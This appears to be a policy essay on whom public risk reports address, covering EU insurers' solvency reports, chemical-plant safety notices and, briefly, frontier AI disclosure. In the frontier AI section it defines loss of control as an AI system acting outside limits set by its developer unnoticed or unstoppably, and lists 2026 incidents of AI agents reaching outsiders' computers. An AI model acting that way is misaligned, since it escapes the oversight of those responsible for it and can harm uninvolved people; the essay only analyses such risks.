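# Who public risk reports are for: insurance policyholders and the people affected by frontier AI

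## Three kinds of stake in a company's risks

An organisation uses a public risk report to tell outsiders what could go wrong in its activities, how likely and how bad that is, and what it does about it. Insurers in the European Union publish one every year. Companies that offer shares to the public include a chapter on risks in the prospectus, operators of dangerous chemical plants must give safety information to people who live nearby, and the companies that build the most capable AI systems now publish risk reports too.

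The readers of a public risk report have different decisions to make, though the usual argument for publishing one is that openness helps everybody. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (Bommasani, Singer and colleagues, 2025), requested by California's governor, argues that transparency can lead to better-informed decisions by consumers, the public and future policymakers. A consumer can pick another product, and a policymaker can write a rule. It is much less obvious what a member of the public who has never used the product should decide after reading about its risks. A report that serves consumers and policymakers well may be of no use to that person. So it matters whom a report is for, and the answer depends on what each reader stands to lose.

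### A fireworks maker and three households

Suppose a couple has paid a small fireworks firm a deposit for a display at their wedding next June. The bride's aunt owns shares in the firm. A family lives behind the shed where the firm keeps its powder.

The couple has a contractual stake, an interest that rests on a promise the company has made to them. They fear that the company will be unable to keep that promise, for instance because it goes bankrupt in May. An insurance policyholder has the same kind of stake, with more money involved. The customer pays now, and the insurer promises to pay after a fire or a burglary.

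The aunt has a financial stake, meaning that she has put money into the company through shares or bonds. She fears that the company will lose value, which can happen even if it breaks no promises. It may deliver every display it has sold and still have a poor year.

The family has exposure without contract, which means that a company's activity could harm it even though it hasn't bought from the company, invested in it or agreed to the risk. Nobody asked the family for its consent to the powder. The family fears an explosion, and the firm's accounts are a bad guide to that risk because the shed can blow up even in the firm's best sales year. More orders may even mean more powder in the shed.

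One person can hold several of these interests (the father next door might own a few shares). The people exposed without a contract are the company's affected publics. The term is plural because they don't all have the same thing at risk. A school down the road, for example, needs different precautions from a pensioner who cannot leave the house quickly. According to *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (Ziosi, Plueckebaum and colleagues, 2026), the standard IEEE 7010-2020 requires organisations to identify the groups that a system affects directly and indirectly. Its list for self-driving cars includes pedestrians, parking enforcers and disability advocates as well as drivers and ridesharing companies.

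### What each of them can do with a report

A report changes something only if a reader acts on it. In *Exit, Voice, and Loyalty* (1970), the economist Albert Hirschman described two ways people respond when an organisation lets them down. They can leave, which he called exit, or they can complain, organise and press for change, which he called voice. Hirschman thought his fellow economists considered only exit, as if customers who stayed with a supplier could do nothing but tolerate poor service.

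Bargaining belongs with exit, because a demand for better terms is effective when the person making it could leave. Market discipline is the pressure on a company when customers and investors learn of its risks and then leave or ask for better terms. People can also claim compensation for a loss or protect themselves against it, two responses that fall outside Hirschman's pair of exit and voice.

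| | The couple (deposit) | The aunt (shares) | The family (behind the shed) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exit | Book another firm, or ask for a smaller deposit | Sell the shares | Move house at their own expense |
| Claim | Ask for the deposit back, alongside the firm's other creditors | Sue if the firm misled her when she bought | Sue for damages after an explosion |
| Self-protection | Insure the wedding | Spread her savings over many companies | Learn what the siren means and where to shelter |
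| Voice | Complain, write a review | Vote at the shareholders' meeting | Go to the council or the local paper, or ask a court to close the shed |

The family can move away, but it bears the whole cost of moving. The firm loses no revenue when the family goes, so its leaving puts no pressure on the firm to store less powder. Hirschman observed that the possibility of leaving gives force to a complaint, but the family cannot use that threat. For its complaints to have force, it needs the backing of someone who can compel the firm, such as a safety inspector, a judge or an elected council.

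The four responses also call for different information. To leave or bargain in time, readers need figures before the deal that they can compare with other firms' figures. The couple, for example, would like to know how many months the fireworks maker could survive without new orders. People making a claim after the harm need a record of what happened and who caused it. To protect themselves, people need only brief instructions, but these must be specific to the place, such as what the alarm sounds like, which way to go and whether to shut the windows.

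Exercising voice probably requires the most technical detail. To show a council that the firm's precautions fall short, people have to know what the precautions are and what a more careful firm would do. Few families could judge that alone, so they rely heavily on intermediaries, people or bodies who read a report and act on behalf of others. Rating agencies do this for bondholders. Regulators, journalists and researchers may do it for neighbours, if they take an interest and the report contains the detail they need.

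### Two tests for what belongs in a report

No company can report everything that might go wrong, so it has to decide which facts matter enough to include. Accountants call this materiality, and there are two tests for it. Under financial materiality, a fact belongs in a report if it matters to the company's value, and under impact materiality, if it matters to the people or surroundings the company affects.

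European Union law requires certain companies to apply both tests in their yearly sustainability statements. EFRAG, which advises the European Commission on reporting standards, sets out the tests in its *2026 Revised ESRS* (2026), the European Sustainability Reporting Standards. For the financial test, companies ask whether a risk could reasonably be expected to materially influence, for example, their cash flows, financial position or cost of capital, considering both the likelihood of the event and the size of the financial effect. For the impact test, they look at harm to people and the environment. They judge harm that has already happened by its severity, and possible harm by both severity and likelihood. Severity depends on how serious the harm is, how many people or how large an area it affects, and how far it could be put right. Any one of these can make a harm severe. If a possible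 harm affects human rights, severity takes precedence over likelihood.

Suppose that smoke from the firm's test firings gives the children in the next street asthma attacks. The firm stays within its permit, nobody sues, and customers neither know nor care. The smoke passes the impact test but fails the financial one, which is possible because, under EFRAG's text, an impact can be material whether or not it affects the company's finances. Now suppose that the firm buys all its cardboard tubes from one supplier, who may double the price. The aunt would want to know this, but it doesn't affect the children's health, so it passes only the financial test.

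A fact that matters to one group can come to matter to the other. If the parents win a lawsuit, or the council withdraws the permit, the smoke becomes a cost and the aunt should hear of it as well. Investors' interests also give the neighbours some protection, since an explosion would ruin the shareholders too, and so the aunt has a reason to vote for a safer shed. But this protection is limited, as a simple calculation with invented figures shows.

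Suppose the firm is worth €10 million, has no liability insurance, and has a one in a thousand chance of an explosion each year. If an explosion would do €10 million of damage to others, and the courts would make the firm pay for all of it, the shareholders' expected loss is €10,000 a year. If there were a hospital next to the shed and the damage would be €500 million, the shareholders' expected loss would still be €10,000 a year, because they cannot lose more than the firm is worth. The expected damage to outsiders would rise from €10,000 to €500,000 a year, and €490,000 of that would go uncompensated even if the courts gave them everything the firm owns. In general, with probability *p*, damage *D* and company worth *W*, shareholders expect to lose *p* × min(*D*, *W*), while outsiders go uncompensated for *p* × max(*D* − *W*, 0). Even when the damage is less than *W*, shareholders bear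 it only to the extent that somebody can make the company pay.

An impact test removes that limit on what a report contains, but the family may still be unable to use the report. EFRAG's text lists two groups of readers for a sustainability statement. The primary group is investors, lenders and other creditors, and the second is business partners, trade unions, employer organisations, civil society and non-governmental organisations. Neither list names neighbours. They count as "affected stakeholders", along with workers and customers, and unions and civil society groups can act as proxies for them. Companies are also allowed to write for readers who already have a reasonable knowledge of the subject. So even where the law requires companies to report harm to outsiders, intermediaries are expected to do much of the reading.

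Choosing whom a report is for can also exclude facts from it. Under the standards, information is material when omitting or obscuring it could reasonably be expected to influence a decision by one of the two groups. An earlier draft allowed companies to omit immaterial information. The European Commission's *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) …/... amending Delegated Regulation (EU) 2023/2772* (2026) turned this permission into a prohibition, so companies "shall not" report such information except in a few defined circumstances. The aim is a shorter document in which the important facts are easier to find, which helps readers. But a company would have trouble justifying a paragraph on what the siren means, since it is unlikely to influence a decision by any lender or campaign group. Companies must use the revised standards from financial year 2027 and may use them for 2026. According to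 Linklaters' *EU Commission adopts revised ESRS and voluntary reporting standard* (2026), the European Parliament and the Council let their objection period expire on 4 September 2026.

Risk managers are similarly split in how they define risk. Ziosi and colleagues contrast two international texts. ISO 31000, a general standard for organisations, defines risk as the effect of uncertainty on objectives, whether good or bad. ISO/IEC Guide 51, which deals with safety, defines it as a combination of the probability and severity of harm to people. Two companies could each publish a "risk report", one using each definition, and the reports could have almost no facts in common. The definitions also lead to different limits on acceptable risk. One established technique bases the limit on how much risk an organisation can take on without endangering its own stability, which may not protect people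 outside it, such as the family behind the shed. For AI, Ziosi and colleagues give priority to the safety definition because they consider protecting human life the main purpose.

### Why frontier AI raises the question

Foundation models are AI models that take large amounts of data and computing power to build and can serve many different applications. Bommasani and colleagues call the most capable of them frontier models, and a frontier developer is a company that trains such models. One severe risk is that somebody might use a model to help make a biological or chemical weapon. Another is that criminals or governments might use one to break into computer systems. Ziosi and colleagues list sophisticated offensive cyber capabilities among the ways frontier AI worsens threats to national security. A third is that people might lose control of an AI system, meaning that it acts outside the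 limits its developer or operator has set and they do not notice or cannot stop it.

Bommasani and colleagues wrote in June 2025 that powerful AI without proper safeguards could cause severe and in some cases irreversible harm, and that experts disagree on the probability. In February 2026 Ziosi and colleagues still found no stable scientific consensus in the field. They compared frontier AI with the British nuclear industry, where a risk of death above one in 10,000 per plant per year is unacceptable and one below one in a million is broadly acceptable. Frontier developers mostly use capability thresholds instead, which are levels of skill in a model that trigger extra safeguards. These thresholds are a proxy for risk and don't include a figure for the likelihood or severity of harm. Frontier developers therefore find "how likely and how bad" harder to supply than anything else a public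 risk report should contain.

Frontier developers' customers and investors can leave, but many of the people threatened by these risks are neither. A patient whose hospital loses its computers to an attacker using an AI model may never have had an account with the developer, and moving to another town would not have helped. An inspector can identify the people at risk from a gunpowder store by checking who lives nearby, but for a frontier model, as Ziosi and colleagues point out, it can be unclear which effects will fall on users and which on others.

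Companies and lawmakers have already had to decide, in several settings, whom to inform about a danger. Six cases allow a comparison:

- the solvency and financial condition report (SFCR), which EU insurers publish every year;
- the safety information that neighbours of chemical plants receive;
- the 2026 prospectus of Anthropic, a frontier developer;
- the risk reports and system cards that AI developers publish themselves, a system card being the document that accompanies a model and describes its tests, capabilities and safeguards;
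- the disclosure rules of California and the European Union;
- the incidents of 2026 in which AI agents, systems that carry out tasks on their own, reached the computers of outsiders.

For each of them, we ask whom the document or notice addresses, what those people can do about the risk, what they learn, and in how much detail.

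## The insurer's solvency report, written for policyholders and market professionals

Someone who buys a pension policy may wait forty years to find out whether the insurer can pay. Customers depend on the insurer staying solvent, meaning that it owns enough to pay what it owes. Solvency II, the European Union's rulebook for insurers since 2016, therefore requires them to hold extra capital. Outsiders can see how much an insurer holds in its yearly solvency and financial condition report (SFCR).

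Insurers have so far written one document for everybody. *The Standard Formula*, a guide by Chaplin, Charalambous and Machado from the law firm Skadden, lists the document's five subjects: business and performance, governance, risk profile, valuation, and capital management. The document must also contain a summary that policyholders can understand. The full report can be long. Utmost Luxembourg's *Solvency and Financial Condition Report Year-End 2025* (2026) runs to 47 pages, and the annex of figures in Croatia osiguranje's *Solvency and financial condition report 2025* begins on page 94.

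### Two readers, two parts

*Directive (EU) 2025/2 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2025) replaced the single-document solvency report with a two-part one. Recital 33 distinguishes policyholders and beneficiaries from analysts and other market professionals. A beneficiary is anyone who has a right under an insurance contract, such as a widow whose husband insured his life. Because the two groups have different needs, the new Article 51 of the Solvency II Directive requires insurers to write a part for each and publish both together.

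According to William Fry's *Solvency II Reform* (2026), Member States have until 29 January 2027 to write the changes into national law, and the new rules apply from the next day. In *Waiting for the European Single Access Point to see some SII review improvements?* (2025), the EU affairs consultant Lieve Lowet expects the first new-style reports, covering financial year 2027, in the second quarter of 2028. Insurers will have 18 weeks from the end of their financial year to publish, four more than before, partly to leave time for an audit.

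Recital 34 says the first part should contain only information likely to matter to the decisions of an average policyholder or beneficiary. Most policyholders have few such decisions: which insurer to buy from, whether to renew and, with a life policy, whether to cash it in early. A fact that affects none of these decisions should be left out, even if it matters a great deal to someone else. The recital does not define "average", though a family with a car policy, a shipping company and a pensioner living on an annuity would all want different information.

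The details are in the European Commission's *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) .../... amending Delegated Regulation (EU) 2015/35* (2025). The Commission published it on 18 February 2026 under the number 2026/269, according to Debevoise's *European Commission Adopts Amendments to the Solvency II Delegated Regulation* (2026). The first part of the solvency report may not exceed five pages. The table shows the main contents of both parts.

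| | For policyholders and beneficiaries | For market professionals |
|---|---|---|
| Business | Large shareholders, the supervisor's contact details, important events, the year's results in simple terms | Also the lines of business, the countries, the auditor and a chart of the group |
| Capital | The capital requirements, the capital held and the ratio between them for two years; any shortfall, its cause and the remedy | Also the quality of the capital, the requirement split by type of risk, and the effect of special valuation rules |
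| Risks | The main risks, how they have changed, and what the insurer does about them | Also concentrations of risk, tests of sensitivity, and how any internal model differs from the standard formula |
| Governance | No section required | Boards and committees, pay policy, outsourcing |
| Valuation | No section required | Methods and assumptions for assets and liabilities |

The Commission also considered how policyholders would read their part of the report. A customer in another Member State where the insurer does business can request it in an official language of that state, and the insurer must send it within ten working days and disclose any machine translation. The insurer may not omit or shorten required information to meet the page limit. This will be easy in a year with little to report, but an insurer that has fallen short of its capital requirement must explain the period, cause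 and remedy of the shortfall, and the remedy's effects, in the same five pages.

In its *Final Report on revised Guidelines on reporting and public disclosure* (2026), EIOPA, the EU's insurance supervisory authority, places every guideline for an individual insurer's SFCR under the professionals' part. EIOPA cut its guidelines on reporting from 39 to 22 in July 2026, with effect from 30 January 2027, and describes the revisions as clarification and streamlining, without new guidance. So beyond the Commission's list, insurers have to work out for themselves what an average policyholder would want to know.

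The exceptions in Article 51 show who each part is for. Reinsurers, which insure other insurers, may skip the policyholders' part. Small and non-complex insurers may reduce the professionals' part to figures alone in two years out of three, but not the policyholders' part.

### A solvency ratio, worked through

Suppose an insurer owns assets worth €1,000 million and estimates that its promises to customers are worth €850 million today. The remaining €150 million is its own funds, the cushion that absorbs losses before customers suffer any. Suppose also that its Solvency Capital Requirement, the amount the law wants it to hold, is €100 million. The solvency ratio is then

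own funds ÷ capital requirement = 150 ÷ 100 = 150%.

Under Article 101 of the 2009 Solvency II Directive, the Solvency Capital Requirement has to cover losses over one year with a probability of 99.5%. An insurer with a requirement of €100 million therefore expects its own funds to fall by more than that amount in only one year out of 200. The insurer calculates the requirement with a standard formula or with its own model, if the supervisor has approved it. Own funds should never fall below a lower threshold, the Minimum Capital Requirement.

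A policyholder who sees a ratio of 150% may conclude that the insurer meets the requirement with €50 million to spare and, if its calculations are right, could get through a very bad year. The report must also give the previous year's ratio, which shows whether the cushion has grown or shrunk.

In the example, the insurer's assets are about 118% of what it owes, and the 150% ratio doesn't measure this. The ratio also doesn't give the probability of failure, because the capital requirement is based on the size of loss at only one probability. The insurer would use up all its own funds if it lost €150 million, and the chance of that depends on how quickly losses become rarer as they get larger. With the same 150% ratio, the chance is about one in 18,000 a year if losses follow a normal distribution around zero, but one in 450 if a loss twice as large is only four times as rare.

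A one-year standard is also a poor guide for someone who needs the insurer for decades. If an insurer starts every year with a ratio of exactly 100% and the years are independent, the chance that it exhausts its own funds at some point in twenty years is 1 − 0.995²⁰, or about 9.5%. In practice supervisors would intervene and the insurer might raise capital, so this is not a forecast. But it shows why a driver who can switch insurers every year may accept a ratio that an annuity buyer should not.

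The ratio also doesn't measure how much customers would lose. If the insurer in the example lost €160 million, it would have €840 million left for promises of €850 million, and customers would be short by about 1%. If it lost €500 million, they would be short by 41%. Both losses exceed the requirement, and the 99.5% standard doesn't distinguish between them.

One valuation rule shows what the average-policyholder test can remove. Insurers value future payments by discounting them, which means working out how much money they would need today to make those payments. At an interest rate of 2%, €100 due in ten years is worth €82 today, and at 2.5% it is worth €78. The volatility adjustment lets insurers use a somewhat higher rate when the extra interest on bonds looks exaggerated, so that a panic in the bond market does not make them seem poorer than they are. If the promises in the example were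 worth €880 million without the adjustment, own funds would be €120 million and, if the requirement stayed the same, the ratio would fall to 120%.

Insurers have to publish the effect of removing the adjustment, but recital 34 places it in the professionals' part because it should not be presumed to matter to an average policyholder's decisions. The policyholders' part would therefore show only the 150%, while the professionals' part would also show the 120%. There is a reasonable case for this, since an untrained reader might mistake the lower figure for the true one. Still, a customer comparing two insurers at 150% might well choose differently if they knew that the adjustment had added 30 points to one figure and nothing to the other. The professionals' part is public, but only readers who already know about the adjustment will think to look there.

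### Checks on what insurers publish

Under the new Article 51a, an auditor must check the balance sheet in the SFCR. The balance sheet supplies the numerator of the solvency ratio, because own funds start from assets minus liabilities. EU law does not require an audit of the denominator, the capital requirement, although Member States may extend the audit to it. The auditor's separate report on the results goes to the supervisor. In the part of the SFCR for market professionals, the insurer names the auditor and describes what the audit covered.

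Small and non-complex insurers need no audit unless their Member State requires one. The European Parliament and Council explain in recital 37 that these insurers are not expected to matter to the EU's financial stability. That reason concerns the economy as a whole, but a family whose house burns down has just as much at stake if its insurer is small.

Insurers cannot withhold a bad solvency ratio. Supervisors may let them withhold some information, for example when publishing it would give competitors a significant undue advantage. As Chaplin and colleagues explain, that permission has never covered capital management, and the 2025 directive also excludes the risk profile. Insurers must sometimes publish before the next yearly report. If an insurer falls significantly short of the Solvency Capital Requirement and its supervisor has received no realistic recovery plan within two months,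 the supervisor must make it publish the extent of the shortfall at once, with the cause and the remedy. Even with a plan, the insurer must publish this information if the shortfall lasts six months. For the Minimum Capital Requirement, the periods are one month and three months.

### From a published ratio to a safer insurer

Market discipline is one of the purposes of the SFCR. To see how it should work, suppose the managers of the insurer in the example sell government bonds and buy shares, hoping for a better return. Shares can lose more of their value, so the capital requirement rises from €100 million to €125 million and the ratio drops from 150% to 120%. Customers and investors notice the drop and understand it. A factory owner moves his fire insurance elsewhere, and lenders ask for more interest. Managers who expect this to cost the insurer more than it would gain from the shares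 will keep the bonds, and policyholders will be safer without having to act.

All of these steps have to work. Readers may miss the change or misunderstand it, they may have no better insurer to switch to, or they may not care because somebody else would bear the loss. The evidence on whether customers respond comes from ratings, the grades that agencies give insurers for financial strength. Epermanis and Harrington (2006), in *Market Discipline in Property/Casualty Insurance*, followed a large panel of property and casualty insurers, which cover risks such as fire, theft and liability. Around the time of each rating change, they looked at abnormal premium growth, which is growth in premium income above or below what would otherwise be expected.

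Insurers' premiums generally fell by a statistically significant amount in the year of a downgrade and in the year after. The declines were larger for insurers whose ratings were already low, and especially large for those that fell below A-. They were also concentrated in commercial insurance, where guaranty funds, which pay claims when an insurer fails, protect customers less than in personal insurance. Epermanis and Harrington also checked whether weak insurers tried to grow fast after a downgrade, taking in premiums now and leaving the claims for later. They found no evidence of this among insurers with an A- or a low rating.

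Premiums may fall after a downgrade because customers leave, or because the insurer is short of capital and decides to write less business. The concentration of the effect in commercial insurance suggests that customers left, as companies have more to lose when the fund covers less, but an insurer may also find it easier to withdraw from a few large contracts than from thousands of household policies. The sharp effect below A- fits a third possibility, that brokers and corporate buyers use the grade as a cut-off. Under all three explanations, the signal was a letter grade from an intermediary, so even if customers reacted to it, they might not react to an SFCR.

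Gatzert and Heidinger (2020), in *An Empirical Analysis of Market Reactions to the First Solvency and Financial Condition Reports*, studied how investors reacted to the first SFCRs, which insurers published in 2017. Their sample includes all exchange-listed insurers in the EU that published one in English. They used an event study, which compares a share's return around the publication date with the return expected from the market's general movement. The difference is the abnormal return. If the expected return is 1% and the share falls by 2%, the abnormal return is minus 3%. They then used regressions and text mining, the automated analysis of wording, to investigate which key figures and features of the text mattered most to investors.

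An event study measures how share prices react to new information. If an insurer has already announced its ratio to investors, its share price may not move when the SFCR comes out, even if every fund manager reads the report. Mutual insurers, which belong to their policyholders, have no share price to study. Shareholders may also see a ratio of 250% as a sign of idle capital that the insurer should pay out as dividends, while policyholders would rather the insurer kept it. So even a strong share price reaction would not show that investors push insurers in the direction policyholders want.

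### If policyholders do not read it

Few car owners probably read an SFCR before they renew their insurance. Comparing insurers is also laborious. Lowet points out that, apart from a collection kept by Ireland's central bank, readers have to go through the websites of more than 2,000 insurers and reinsurers. The EU plans a single access point for company information, but insurers will not have to submit their SFCRs to it until January 2030.

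The usual reply is that others read the reports for them. Rating agencies turn the figures into a grade, brokers steer clients away from weak insurers, and supervisors can order an insurer to fix problems. Insurance suits market discipline unusually well in this respect, because the same own funds back all of an insurer's policies. Policyholders who never read a page therefore benefit too. An insurer that rebuilds its own funds to win back a broker's corporate clients also makes its household customers safer.

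This reply supports the report's long second part better than its five-page first part. Professionals will use the second part, and Lowet observes that reinsurers may drop the first because the second already contains its information. Supervisors also receive confidential reports. The first part is therefore worth writing only if it helps the policyholders who read it. They can use it to compare two ratios, learn of a breach and find the supervisor's contact details, which gives them a reason to leave and somewhere to complain.

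Guarantee schemes reduce even that motive. Suppose a household expects a claim of €20,000 and puts the chance that its insurer fails first at one in 1,000. If a failed insurer paid nothing, the expected loss would be €20. If a scheme covered 90% of the claim, the expected loss would be €2, which hardly justifies the time needed to read a solvency report. Consistent with this reasoning, Epermanis and Harrington found that the response to downgrades was concentrated where protection was narrower. Schemes protect people who cannot judge an insurer, but that protection also means fewer customers monitor it. Member States that rely on schemes therefore have to depend more on capital rules and supervisors, and less on people reading solvency reports.

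### The injured cyclist

Suppose a driver knocks down a cyclist, and the driver's insurer owes the cyclist compensation. She did not choose that insurer or pay it a premium. If the SFCR were only for people who buy insurance, it would not be for her.

On a natural reading, EU law counts the injured cyclist among the SFCR's intended readers. The first part of the report is addressed to beneficiaries as well as policyholders. Under Recital 16 of the 2009 Solvency II Directive, "beneficiary" is meant to cover any person or organisation entitled to a right under an insurance contract, whether or not they bought the policy. The EU's motor insurance directive, also from 2009, gives people injured by an insured vehicle a direct claim against the insurer, so the cyclist has a right based on the driver's contract.

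The rules for captives follow the same pattern. A captive is an insurer that a group of companies owns to cover the group's own risks. Under Article 51, it may omit the policyholders' part and give professionals only figures, provided that the people and companies it covers belong almost entirely to the group and that it writes no compulsory third-party liability insurance. The second condition probably exists because outsiders like the cyclist may depend on the solvency of a captive that writes such insurance, though the article does not give this reason. Voluntary liability cover does not end the exemption, although the victims may need the money just as badly.

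Counting the cyclist as a reader helps her only a little. Before the accident, she was one of millions of people whom some driver might hit, so she could not know whose solvency to check, and she never had the option of leaving the insurer. After the accident, the report may help her with one decision. If the insurer offers a choice between a single payment now and a monthly sum for life, a weak solvency ratio is a reason to take the single payment. But her decision would depend on the insurer's condition decades ahead, so a test based on the average policyholder suits her poorly.

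The SFCR covers the insurer's ability to pay, so she also learns nothing from it about the danger that put her in hospital. The same would be true for the family living behind the fireworks maker's shed in the earlier example. If the firm had liability insurance, the family could look up whether the insurer was likely to have the money after an explosion, but not how likely an explosion was or where to shelter. The family would be exposed to that risk without a contract, and the insurer's report is not written for people in that position.

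The claim that insurance reports serve only contract holders is therefore too narrow if "contract holders" means buyers, but it is more defensible if the term includes anyone whose right rests on a contract, even one that somebody else signed.

### Insurers that could harm the wider economy

The failure of a very large insurer can hurt people who have no claim on it. If it has to sell billions of euros of company bonds quickly, their price falls, and a pension fund holding the same bonds loses money. According to Recital 25 of the 2025 directive, insurance activities could trigger or amplify risks to financial stability.

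Article 51 requires insurers that are relevant to the stability of the EU's financial systems to add information on risk sensitivity to their SFCR, which means how far their capital position would move if conditions changed. The insurer in the worked example might report that a one-percentage-point fall in interest rates would take its ratio from 150% to 125%. An analyst or a central bank could collect such figures from several large insurers and see whether the same shock would weaken all of them together. EIOPA's guidelines on reporting for financial stability purposes contain criteria for identifying these insurers. According to Mondaq's *Insurance Quarterly Legal And Regulatory Update* (2026), EIOPA completed a revised set in March 2026.

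It is still unclear whether only these insurers must disclose the information. The directive limits the duty to them, but Article 297 of the Commission's regulation requires the methods, assumptions and results of sensitivity analysis without that limit. EIOPA (2026) received a question about the mismatch on 1 April 2026 and forwarded it to the Commission. If the duty covers every insurer, the SFCR's special disclosure for the sake of the wider economy will become a general one that helps the economy only incidentally.

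This case stretches the claim about contract holders further than the cyclist example does. The law selects these insurers because of the damage they could do to people who have no contract with them, so those people are part of the reason for the disclosure, even though they are not its readers. The information belongs in the part for market professionals, and people without a contract benefit only if analysts or authorities act on it.

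The SFCR also measures only effects on the insurer, such as how much a market shock would hurt it in a sensitivity test. The pension fund's members would want to know how much the insurer's troubles could hurt the markets. Under the new Article 45, a supervisor can ask an insurer to examine which of its activities might become sources of systemic risk. The insurer reports the results confidentially to the supervisor, and the SFCR need not include them.

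## Chemical plant safety information, written for neighbours

Most people who live beside a chemical plant are exposed to its risks without having a contract with it. In July 1976, a plant north of Milan released a cloud containing dioxin, a highly toxic chemical, over the town of Seveso, and more than a week passed before residents learned what was in it. Europe's rules on major chemical accidents are named after the town. The current version, the Seveso III Directive (2012/18/EU), requires governments to make sure that neighbours know about the danger before an accident happens.

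### What the neighbours receive

The directive applies to sites that hold more than certain quantities of dangerous substances. Sites with the largest quantities are called "upper-tier" and have extra duties. A small fireworks store could fall below the thresholds, and the family living behind it would then have no rights under the directive. Article 14 sets out which members of the public must receive information and how, and Annex V lists what that information must include.

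| Information | Sites | How people get it |
|---|---|---|
| The operator's name and address, what the site does, the dangerous substances and their main dangers, how the public will get a warning, what to do in an accident, the date of the last inspection visit | All | Permanently available, including online |
| The main types of major accident, their possible effects on health and the environment, the measures to control them, relevant parts of the emergency plan for the surrounding area | Upper-tier | Permanently available, including online |
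| A notice with safety measures and instructions for an accident, plus all the information above | Upper-tier | Delivered without request to everyone an accident is likely to affect, at least every five years |
| The safety report and the inventory of dangerous substances | Upper-tier | On request |

The delivered notice comes closest to what the family behind the shed would need. Schools, hospitals and other places open to the public must receive it too, and it has to be "clear and intelligible". If a plant stores chlorine, a poisonous gas heavier than air, a good notice would tell people to go indoors, shut the windows and move upstairs when they hear the siren. It might add that parents should not drive to the school, because the teachers have the same instructions.

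Annex V does not require an estimate of how likely an accident is. This doesn't affect someone deciding whether to shut a window, but it matters a great deal to someone thinking of buying a house near the plant or trying to stop it expanding. They have to ask for the safety report, which contains the operator's analysis of possible accidents. If parts of the report are confidential, for example for security reasons, the public gets an amended version. This may be a non-technical summary, but it must include at least general information on the hazards and their possible effects on people and the environment. The date of the last inspection also helps residents have a say, since they can ask for more details of the inspection and take them to the council.

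### Deciding who is a neighbour

The directive does not specify how far from the site the notices must go. Struckl and Wood's *Good Practice Report* (2024) draws on a 2022 workshop that the European Commission's research centre held for inspectors from 25 EU countries to describe how countries set this distance. In most of these countries, the operator estimates how far the effects of an accident could reach, and everyone within that distance should get the notice.

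Who gets a notice depends on which accident the operator or authority assumes. According to Struckl and Wood, the most common practice is to assume a catastrophe that is unlikely but plausible, rather than the worst conceivable one. Suppose 1,000 people live on each square kilometre around a plant. A gas cloud that is dangerous up to one kilometre away threatens about 3,100 people, and one dangerous up to five kilometres away threatens about 78,500. A household three kilometres from the plant would get a notice only in the second case. An operator that has to pay for the notices has a reason to prefer the shorter distance, so an authority should check its estimate.

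Governments know much less about whether the notices work. Nearly all the countries at the workshop said they do not actively check whether people have read and understood the information, and the directive doesn't require them to. Technical experts generally write the notices, and Struckl and Wood doubt that the public will understand technical language. They also describe a choice between giving more detail to be transparent and giving less to avoid frightening people. One aim they list is to reassure the community that the operator understands its risks and manages them properly. That aim can conflict with the others, because a notice that makes an accident sound unlikely gives a parent little reason to learn to recognise the siren.

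Struckl and Wood point out that most people take little interest in a risk until there is an emergency. This is a good reason to deliver the notice without waiting for a request, since a website mainly reaches people who are already looking for it. But a family that moves in just after a delivery could wait almost five years for the next one, and at least one country has shortened the interval to three years. Struckl and Wood also suggest asking doctors and teachers, whom residents already trust, to help explain the risks.

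### Pollution records and worst-case accidents in the United States

American law has separate programmes for toxic releases from factories and for potential accidents at them. In 1986, two years after a gas leak at a pesticide plant killed thousands of people in Bhopal, India, Congress passed the Emergency Planning and Community Right-to-Know Act, which created a public database of toxic releases called the Toxics Release Inventory. *Public Disclosure of Private Information as a Tool for Regulating Environmental Emissions* (Bui, 2005) explains that manufacturing plants with at least ten full-time employees must report to the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) if they make or use more than a threshold amount of a listed substance. The list grew from just over 300 substances in 1987 to more than 600 by 1995. A resident can use the database to look up what a factory released last year, but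 not to judge whether one of its tanks might burst.

EPA's Risk Management Program, established in 1996, covers accidents. Plants that hold more than threshold amounts of certain toxic or flammable substances must send EPA a risk management plan. The plan's off-site consequence analysis estimates how far from the plant a worst-case release could harm people and how many people live within that distance. This analysis could also help a terrorist choose a target. Mondaq's *RMP Rulemaking Redux – Update* (2026) reports that Congress limited access to the analysis in 1999 because of concerns about making the plans public.

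Anyone who wants to study a worst-case analysis now generally has to visit a federal reading room. PolicyRisk's *EPA Seeks to Renew Chemical Accident Data Reporting Rules* reports that there are 55 of these rooms. Visitors may look at the analyses for up to ten sites a month. EPA's *Federal Reading Rooms* explains that they may take notes but may not photocopy the documents or take them away. Some state and local emergency planning bodies also provide access. From home, people can use an EPA service to ask whether an address might be in the danger zone of one or more plants.

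Ten sites a month is enough for a family worried about a nearby plant, but a journalist comparing every plant in a state with 300 of them would need two and a half years. The limit therefore restricts intermediaries much more than neighbours, although neighbours may depend on an intermediary to notice that their plant is more dangerous than similar ones elsewhere. Few people seem to use the system. PolicyRisk reports that EPA expected about 385 respondents a year under these rules, including state and local agencies and members of the public. By comparison, Earthjustice, an environmental law group that campaigns for stricter rules, estimates in *Five Things to Know About Chemical Disaster Prevention* (2026) that more than 175 million Americans live under the threat of a chemical disaster.

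### Public access in 2025 and 2026

The 1999 restriction covers only the off-site consequence analysis. EPA's *Accessing RMP Data* notes that risk management plans are by law available to the public, and in March 2024 the agency put some of their contents online in a searchable tool. According to EPA's *How to Access Risk Management Plan Information*, users could look up a plant's regulated substances, related health and safety information, accident history and emergency response information. EPA removed the tool in April 2025. The Lever reported in *The Government's Chemical Disaster Tracking Tool Just Went Dark* (2025) that chemical industry lobbyists had demanded the removal. The Coalition to Prevent Chemical Disasters, in *Coalition calls for reinstatement of public data tool* (2025), urged the agency to restore the tool, arguing that online access would save lives.

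The duty of plants themselves to give the public information about chemical hazards has been even less settled. EPA adopted it in 2017, rescinded it in 2019 before plants had to comply, and restored it in 2024. Plants do not have to comply until 10 May 2027, and Mondaq's *RMP Rulemaking Redux – Again* (2026) reports that EPA proposed changing the requirements again on 24 February 2026.

National Law Review's *EPA Proposes to Revise RMP Regulations (Again)* (2026) reports that under the proposed rule, plants would no longer have to answer requests from the public. EPA would instead publish a fixed list of information through the online tool, which would have no map and which people could search only by county or facility name. A resident who didn't know the plant's name would have to look through the whole county, and might miss a plant just across the county line. EPA expected to issue a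 final rule in late 2026.

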